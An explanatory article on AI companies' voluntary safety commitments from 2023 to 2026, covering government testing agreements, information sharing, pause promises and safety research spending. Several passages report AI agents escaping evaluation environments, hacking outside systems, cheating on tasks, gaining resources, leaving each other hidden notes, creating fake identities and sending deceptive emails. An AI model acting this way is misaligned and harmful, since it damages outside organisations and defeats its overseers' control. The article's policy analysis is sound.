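# Voluntary Commitments by AI Companies to Inform Governments, Fund Safety Research and Pause on Dangerous Test Results

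## What AI companies have promised, and to whom

Voluntary commitments by AI companies are public promises about safety that no law required them to make. Since July 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have made many such promises, individually and jointly, usually because a government asked. Three promises bear most directly on the risk of severe harm. The first two are to tell governments what a company learns about the dangers of its models and to pay for research that would make models safer. The third, by far the most demanding, is to stop work on a model when tests show a danger that the company cannot contain.

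Governments asked for promises before they passed laws partly because promises could take effect at once. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the companies took on their commitments "immediately", while the Biden administration was still pursuing legislation in Congress. Testing was arguably also hard to legislate, because a law that orders companies to test their models has to specify the tests. The companies and the White House agreed in that text that evaluating a model's safety was "an open area of scientific inquiry". At the time, the administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A 2023 client alert from the law firm Crowell, *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, also treated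 binding rules as increasingly crucial.

By 2026 the American position had changed. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described Congress as at an impasse and President Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force. The speed of technical change, which in 2023 had been a reason to begin with promises, now served as a reason not to go beyond them.

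A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law required a company to make, though the company may have acted under heavy political pressure. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, so the group changes as companies catch up or fall behind. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help to build a biological weapon. A *threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which a company has said it will act. *Safeguards* are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft. A *safety framework* is the published document in which a company sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and promised responses. In a hypothetical framework, a company might promise that if an evaluation shows that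 a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen (the threshold), it will not release the model until filters of a stated strength are in place (the safeguard).

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the first shared document on 21 July 2023 with seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, namely Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed alone on 26 July 2024, which brought the number to 16. The commitments come under eight headings:

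1. Test models for misuse, societal risks and national security risks, using both internal and outside "red teams" (people who attack a system in order to find its faults).
2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Invest in protection against hackers and disloyal insiders, so that nobody steals unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
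4. Reward outsiders who find and report faults.
5. Build tools, such as watermarks, that let users recognise AI-made sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what each model can do, where it fails and which uses suit it.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

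Under the first heading, the companies agreed that their testers would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, to hacking, to a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, and to its capacity to copy itself. In the same passage, they made the more technical of their research promises, which were to advance work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its decisions) and on robustness against misuse. The wording is weak throughout. Companies would "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to advancing safety research, and neither promise includes a sum, headcount or date.

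None of the eight commitments in the July text requires a company to hold a model back, although the White House's introduction says companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public. A company whose red team found something alarming had promised to include the finding in a public report, so far as disclosure was responsible, and had made a general promise to share what it knew. It could do both and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

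The definition of the models covered also changed between the first wave and the second. In July, the commitments that mention particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 named as that frontier. The White House's September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. The reason is probably that several of the September signatories were well behind the leaders and might never have trained a model covered by the July wording.

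Both definitions, though, leave out a new model that is cheaper or more specialised than its predecessor but not more powerful overall. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to the day of signing or changes as the technology advances. If it refers to the day of signing, the July text would cover nearly every major model since 2023. Otherwise, it would cover only a model more powerful than everything else on the market. The answer affects five of the eight commitments (red-teaming, model weights, fault-finding rewards, watermarks and public reports) but not those on information sharing, research and social benefit.

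Other September changes loosened the text. The signatories would carry out red-teaming, and share information through their common forum, in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". They would test for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These allowances are reasonable for companies as different as Palantir and Stability AI, but they also give a company more grounds to justify not doing something.

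### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promise to stop came through a series of international summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger thezvi recalls that its practical focus was "Responsible Scaling Policies", an early name for safety frameworks, and that governments secured commitments on these from the major companies. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul.

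The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The group was more international than the White House's and included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Four others joined later, including Nvidia.

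Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it had adequately reduced them, explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and say what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also committed, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations could keep the risks below the thresholds, and most later argument about pausing is based on this commitment.

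This goes further than anything in the 2023 text because it includes the word "develop". A promise not to develop a model can apply during training, so it covers dangers that arise inside the company, such as theft of the model or misbehaviour during testing, whereas a promise not to deploy takes effect only when a finished model is about to reach customers.

The weakness of this commitment is that each company decides whether it has to stop. It chooses its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government only "as appropriate", runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its mitigations are enough. A company that sets high thresholds or judges its safeguards to be sufficient can therefore keep the commitment without ever stopping. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published the change and their reasons.

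The Seoul text is also slightly firmer than the White House text on the other two promises. Companies agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, more detailed information that they could not make public. They agreed to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, and to assign "sufficient resources" to the work. They also repeated the eight White House practices almost word for word.

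### What led to the accord of 2026

The second Trump administration at first moved away from all this. According to a June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president eliminated the previous administration's AI policies immediately upon taking office, and in December 2025 he signed an order against the burden of differing state laws. But the fact sheet accompanied a new order, signed on 2 June 2026. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reported that this order asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the meeting produced a further voluntary framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*,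 reported that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller developers were unhappy.

A break-in made these talks urgent. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) trace the episode back to May, when agents began to get loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. According to their timeline, larger waves of online activity followed in June, the agents hacked other companies in July, and OpenAI made its first partial disclosure only at the end of that month. The three have long campaigned against building such systems, and their account reflects that position.

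The evaluation group METR published an investigation of the incident in August 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that by then it was clear the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. They describe swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on their tasks and to gain resources and internet access.

The break-in began while the agents were taking a test of the kind that companies had promised to run, and the test led to the harm to an outside company. The red-teaming promised in 2023 was for "major public releases", so it largely didn't cover a model that did damage before release.

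Other AI companies had incidents too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and notes that Meta disclosed a testing incident. In late September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also got into the sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. By then, several company heads had publicly called for slower development. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the hacking began.

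### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and has one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier documents, did not sign this one.

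A news agency report, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), reproduces nearly all of the text, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) prints many of the operative phrases in quotation marks. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
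- **An internal checking team.** A separate team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

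The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. The furthest they went on legislation was to say, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

The summer's events plainly influenced the first layer, which extends to training and names hacking by the models themselves. The third layer, an audit, is new among the shared documents. In 2023 companies promised to let outsiders attack their models, whereas an auditor examines the company's controls, which is a different and potentially wider job. But the audit tests only whether the controls operate as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully pass weak controls that worked as designed.

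Breaching the accord carries no penalty. Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement, and Mascellino found that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business conduct. At the signing he spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that within days he had put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that would consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Clayton leads the force with three other officials. Stan pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that it has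 no statutory authority. It can question companies but has no power of its own to compel answers.

The table sets the wording of the three documents side by side.

| Document | Informing governments | Funding safety research | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | "Work toward information sharing" with companies and governments on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards; engage closely with governments "as appropriate" | "Prioritize research on societal risks"; advance safety research, including interpretability and robustness; no amount | No commitment; the introduction states a duty to make products safe before release |
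| Seoul commitments (2024) | Share more detailed, non-public information with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate" | Continually invest in the ability to assess and reduce risks; assign "sufficient resources"; no amount | "Not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
| White House accord (2026) | No reporting to government in the four layers; reports go to a committee of the company's own board | No research commitment in the four layers; companies must staff an internal checking team and engage an outside auditor or evaluator | No pause in the four layers; companies ensure that "any issues are remediated" |

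The accord, the newest document in the table, offers the most on checking and the least on the three promises, so the promises do not grow steadily stronger over time. All six companies had already signed the Seoul text, Nvidia as a late signatory, and the accord neither withdraws nor repeats what they promised there. The omission is odd because OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, according to the Associated Press (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

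### How people received the accord

The administration treated the accord as an achievement in itself, while two of the signatories claimed less for it. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts his reaction with that of Amodei, who called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also spoke of a start.

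Outside the companies, support came mostly from people who value flexibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

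Critics objected most to letting the companies police themselves. Wheeler (2026) argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, that companies may still define the scope and scale of their own oversight, and the "as intended" standard supports his point. Görgen objected that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking, since the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the approach altogether, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

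Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies already took some of these steps or had already promised to, which weakens the case that the accord changed their behaviour. The accord still has some value because it gives any company without an independent board committee a specific commitment to create one, and outsiders can check whether the committee exists. The critics have a stronger case about what happens in committee meetings, because the accord doesn't require anyone to publish anything about them.

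### Shared pledges elsewhere

Other governments have sought similar promises, with mixed results. In October 2023 the G7 countries published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, but governments wrote it and it contains no promise to stop like the one in the Seoul commitments. Companies have signed the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so it is closer to law than to a standalone promise.

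The summit series lost its original purpose after Seoul. The Seoul frameworks were due at the Paris meeting of February 2025, but thezvi, a committed critic, judged that the meeting amounted to coordination against AI safety. At the next summit, in India in February 2026, the American delegation openly advocated "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Talks continued elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes frontier AI executives joining the G7 leaders at Évian and all 193 UN member states meeting in Geneva in July.

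In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the country's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, give dedicated teams responsibility for safety, protect data, be more open about their models and research frontier safety. These commitments resemble the 2023 White House ones more than the Seoul promise to halt.

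The leading American and Chinese developers have not signed any document as a group, although one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul text at the outset. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later, Trump rejected calls for wider cooperation on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), which also reported the agreement. He told reporters his reason was that the United States was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?"

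## Sharing safety information with governments

A company's promise to share safety information with a government could mean letting officials test a model, sending them the results of its own tests, reporting incidents, warning of attacks on its systems, or forecasting what its next models will be able to do. The shared commitments mostly leave the choice to the company. Officials can use test results to influence a release only if they receive them before the release, whereas incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

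### What a company can share

*Pre-deployment access* means letting a government body or outside evaluator test a model before its release. The usual recipient in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in Britain it is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both generally receive a nearly finished model in the last weeks before launch and can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. With full safeguards in place, a refusal might show only that a filter worked, and testers would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past it.

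Evaluation results are easier to share, and a company can send them during training. Officials can compare them with other companies' results and ask for further tests. But the results depend on which tests the company chose and how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, so weak testing can produce reassuring results.

Incident reports are most useful to agencies that can warn victims or contain damage. They can also concern models that no customer has used. Nolan recounts that OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository about two months before the Hugging Face break-in. A promise to report incidents that harm people outside the company would not have covered those notes, although they were probably the best early warning available.

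Reports of security threats, such as attempts to steal model weights or newly found ways round safeguards, lose their value within days because recipients mainly use them to fix the weakness or alert others. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the official text of the order President Trump signed on 2 June, creates a channel for related information about software vulnerabilities. It directs the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, which will check the vulnerabilities and distribute patches. This helps when a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, but the clearinghouse's stated job does not include flaws in the model's own safeguards.

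Forecasts come earliest, ideally before a company starts a large training run. They give officials time to hire testers, design evaluations and strengthen defences. But officials can't verify forecasts, and companies have good reason to keep them private because they disclose product plans and may turn out wrong. The shared commitments set no deadline for telling governments about a coming model.

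### The American testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed the first American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models", according to the announcement quoted on longform.social. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had since renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

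On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That brought the number of companies with agreements to five, not including Meta or Amazon. The unit has since appeared as CAISSI in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), presumably because the administration switched to the term "super intelligence".

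The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not list the models or describe what any company changed as a result, so the figure is evidence that CAISI had regular access to models, but not that its evaluations influenced the companies.

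NIST also intended the agreements to serve more than safety, by helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A company that hands over a model for a biosecurity test may therefore also be informing trade and industrial policy.

### How GPT-5.6 went through review

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, shows how the process works when the government is worried. The company had already signed its testing agreement, which no law required. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before 12 June and that officials had previewed the model's abilities. Up to that point, OpenAI controlled what officials saw and when.

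Officials control the testing step because they choose what to measure. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a rare public report on their testing of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released in October. The institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to defeat its safeguards. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods.

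After testing, officials report their findings to the company, which decides what to fix. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", and under such an agreement a company can still launch on schedule after a bad report.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science, then asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI agreed, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released the model more widely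 on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request.

In July, Britain's AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, giving them internet access and switching off key cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and began building tighter network controls. Removing safeguards makes a test more informative, but a government laboratory that does so needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

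Testing agreements give officials no power to demand a model, choose when they get access, order fixes or delay a release. An administration official said in the summer of 2026 that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

But the government has powers outside the agreements. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had received an export control directive requiring it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It disabled both for all customers in response, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a post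 on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the department's Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks".

OpenAI agreed to the limited release while a government order kept its rival's best models off the market, so its consent is weak evidence that a purely voluntary system works. The same doubt applies to the lists of organisations that get early access to the most capable models for cyber defence. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the companies now needed government approval for those lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

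### What the order of June 2026 asks for

Executive Order 14409 places no duty on any company. It instructs officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
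- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

In the Federal Register text, the 30-day period ends when the company gives the model to its first trusted partners, which may be well before public release. News reports have often described it as the 30 days before public release. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a company that offered two days would meet the terms. The administration had rejected a May draft with a 90-day window, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

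The order is narrow in subject too. Officials are to identify covered models by their "advanced cyber capabilities", using a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A model that could help build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The section on frontier models also does not mention companies' own test results, incidents inside a company or forecasts.

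The framework that followed may be somewhat broader, but the White House has kept it secret. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported, from people briefed on it, that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", without clearly defining either phrase. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees would have only limited access. Nolan reads this as a possible limit on a company's use of its own unreleased model, which would address a danger that most release-based promises do not cover. But officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to launch, when staff may already have been using the model for months.

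The leading companies appear to be taking part. OpenAI gave officials an early look at GPT-5.6, and Google said on 21 July that it had done the same with its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Both cases came before the White House's evaluation framework was ready. The companies at the White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

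Outsiders can't check compliance more closely than that because they don't know the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents.

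### Britain's dispute over early access

Britain asked AI companies for access to their models before the United States had an institute that could receive such access. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to giving "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley summit in November, he announced a wider agreement between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release.

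In April 2024, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* reported that AI companies were mostly not letting Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given the institute access, and Anthropic had released its latest models in March without a pre-release test. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

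It is unclear whether the companies broke a promise, because nobody had defined its terms. "Priority access" could mean generous access to a model already on sale, and neither announcement named a model or a date. At the least, the companies had let a prime minister describe their promise in stronger terms than they were meeting at the time.

Access improved within months. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of the model and OpenAI's o1 later that year.

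On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official giving a blunter reason, "because they're American companies".

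By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times. American developers could again give Britain early access without defying their own government. The obstacle in 2024 had been the companies' reluctance and the vagueness of what they had agreed, but while the 2026 request stood, a company could keep its promise to Britain only by refusing the White House. Commitments to several governments should account for such conflicts.

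### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies also share safety information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, threats such as misuse or unauthorised access, and capabilities that could endanger the public. For instance, if one company finds a way to make its model give weapons advice, it can warn the others before someone tries the same method on theirs. Competition law limits what else rivals can tell each other.

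The forum's agreement is between member companies and includes no government. Officials learn of a shared warning only if a member or the forum chooses to pass it on, and the public can't tell from a company's membership how often that happens. One reason to keep the channel private is that engineers may report a flaw faster to other engineers than to an agency with lawyers. But taking part in the forum doesn't prove that a company has kept its promise to inform governments, so sharing with other companies and sharing with governments need separate commitments.

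### Obstacles to sharing, and the replies to them

Companies worry first about trade secrets. The order provides for confidentiality, intellectual property protection and limits on use, but a legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the details will depend on implementation. The order's closing provisions also state that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. Companies can limit this risk in part by keeping the model on their own computers, since testers can learn a great deal by sending it questions and rarely need its training methods.

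Leaks are a related concern, because a model stripped of its safeguards would be valuable to a spy or a criminal. The framework's access logs and secure storage are sensible precautions, as is CAISI's classified testing. But officials from several agencies run the framework's review, and each additional participant adds some risk. Classifying findings also makes it harder to warn the public or independent researchers.

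The fear that disclosures will be used in enforcement became more concrete in June 2026, when the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed the export controls on Anthropic. Even if CAISI's tests played no part in that decision, a cautious company lawyer would notice that the tester and the enforcer report to the same secretary. Officials could respond by promising not to punish a company on the basis of its own prompt report, as aviation regulators have long done for many pilots' reports. The protection should stop short of full immunity, or a careless company could escape the consequences of an accident by being the first to report it.

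The length of the testing period is harder to settle. Testers need weeks to find out what a model can do, while companies fear losing customers to rivals each day they wait. Earlier access would help both sides, because testers could prepare their methods on an unfinished version and use the last days to check what had changed. The administration's preference for near-final models conflicts with this approach. If testers run out of time, they should at least record which tests they did not finish, so that nobody mistakes missing results for good ones.

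Governments also lack specialists, and outside help only partly fills the gap. In October 2026 Scale AI, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through its partnership with CAISI, the American centre, to help agencies judge the risks of models. CAISI can also draw on experts from other agencies through a task force. But staff also need a secure mandate. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that CAISI would probably go on testing models but might not be able to publish its findings. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for the unit to be strengthened.

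The hardest conflict of interest to remove is that governments are also customers for the models they test. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that within about two months the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies adopt the company's new models anyway. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, received full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the White House had set clear parameters for its use. An agency that wants to use a model has a motive to approve it quickly, and one in a contract dispute could use a safety review as leverage. Governments can reduce the problem by separating testers from buyers and barring agencies from using test access for their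 own operations. Executive Order 14409 instead combines testing and early use for cyber defence in one framework.

### What a precise pledge would contain

A pledge that outsiders could hold a company to would fill in six fields. The figures below are illustrations of the precision needed.

| Field | Wording that leaves the choice open | A precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | "Information on risks" | The model with and without safeguards; all dangerous-capability results, including failed or unfinished tests; incidents during internal use; notice of planned large training runs |
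| Deadline | "Up to 30 days" | At least 30 days before anyone outside the company uses the model; an earlier version before wide internal use; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Recipient | "Governments, as appropriate" | A named office in each country, with a substitute if that office closes, and a public notice if one government blocks sharing with another |
| Permitted uses | None stated | Testing, advice on safeguards and warnings to people at risk; no purchasing decisions, operational use or transfer to competitors |
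| Protection for the discloser | "Appropriate confidentiality" | Signed secrecy terms, access logs, and no penalty based solely on a prompt and honest report |
| Public confirmation | None | A statement at release giving the model version, the recipient, the dates of access and whether testing finished |

A company can fill in four of these fields on its own. Permitted uses and protection from penalties depend on the government office receiving the information, so they belong in a signed agreement with that office. The company should publish those terms even if the findings stay secret. Where the law already sets a deadline for reporting incidents, the pledge is useful mainly for events the law doesn't cover, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May.

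Public confirmation is the easiest field to add. A statement that CAISI had a named model for 24 days and completed its cyber tests but not its biological ones would reveal no instructions for making weapons and very little of commercial value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions, and such a statement would partly provide it. The recipient should publish a matching statement, since a company's claim to have shared a model is much easier to believe when the office that received it gives the same dates.

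## Setting a minimum for safety research spending

The promises of 2023 and 2024 to fund safety research do not specify amounts, so a company can keep them at almost any level of spending. A *safety spending floor*, a promised minimum of money, computing power or staff, would prevent this. But the same company can look careless or generous depending on how it defines safety research.

### Why companies spend too little on their own

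When a company pays for safety research and publishes the results, its rivals can use them for free. Suppose a $100 million research project would save each of five competing companies $40 million in later accidents and repairs. The project is worth $200 million to the group, but a company that pays for it alone loses $60 million, so none of them does. If each company pays for one such project, each spends $100 million and saves $200 million.

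A company would do better still by letting the other four pay, gaining $160 million at no cost instead of a net $100 million if it contributed. This is an example of the general problem of rivals waiting for each other, and it is why the minimum has to apply to all five. The figures also leave out the public's losses, which appear in no company's accounts even though the public would suffer much of the harm from a serious accident.

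Safety research also uses resources a company needs to compete. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more able. Chips used for safety research don't earn revenue or speed up the next model, so a rival that sets aside fewer of them gets ahead. If all the leading companies move the same share of their computing power to safety research, none falls behind another signatory, though all of them may lose ground to a company that has not signed the commitment.

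Equal spending alone doesn't produce the shared benefit, because a company that met the minimum with secret research would bear the cost and leave its rivals no safer. The commitment should therefore require companies to publish their safety research, except for findings that would help attackers.

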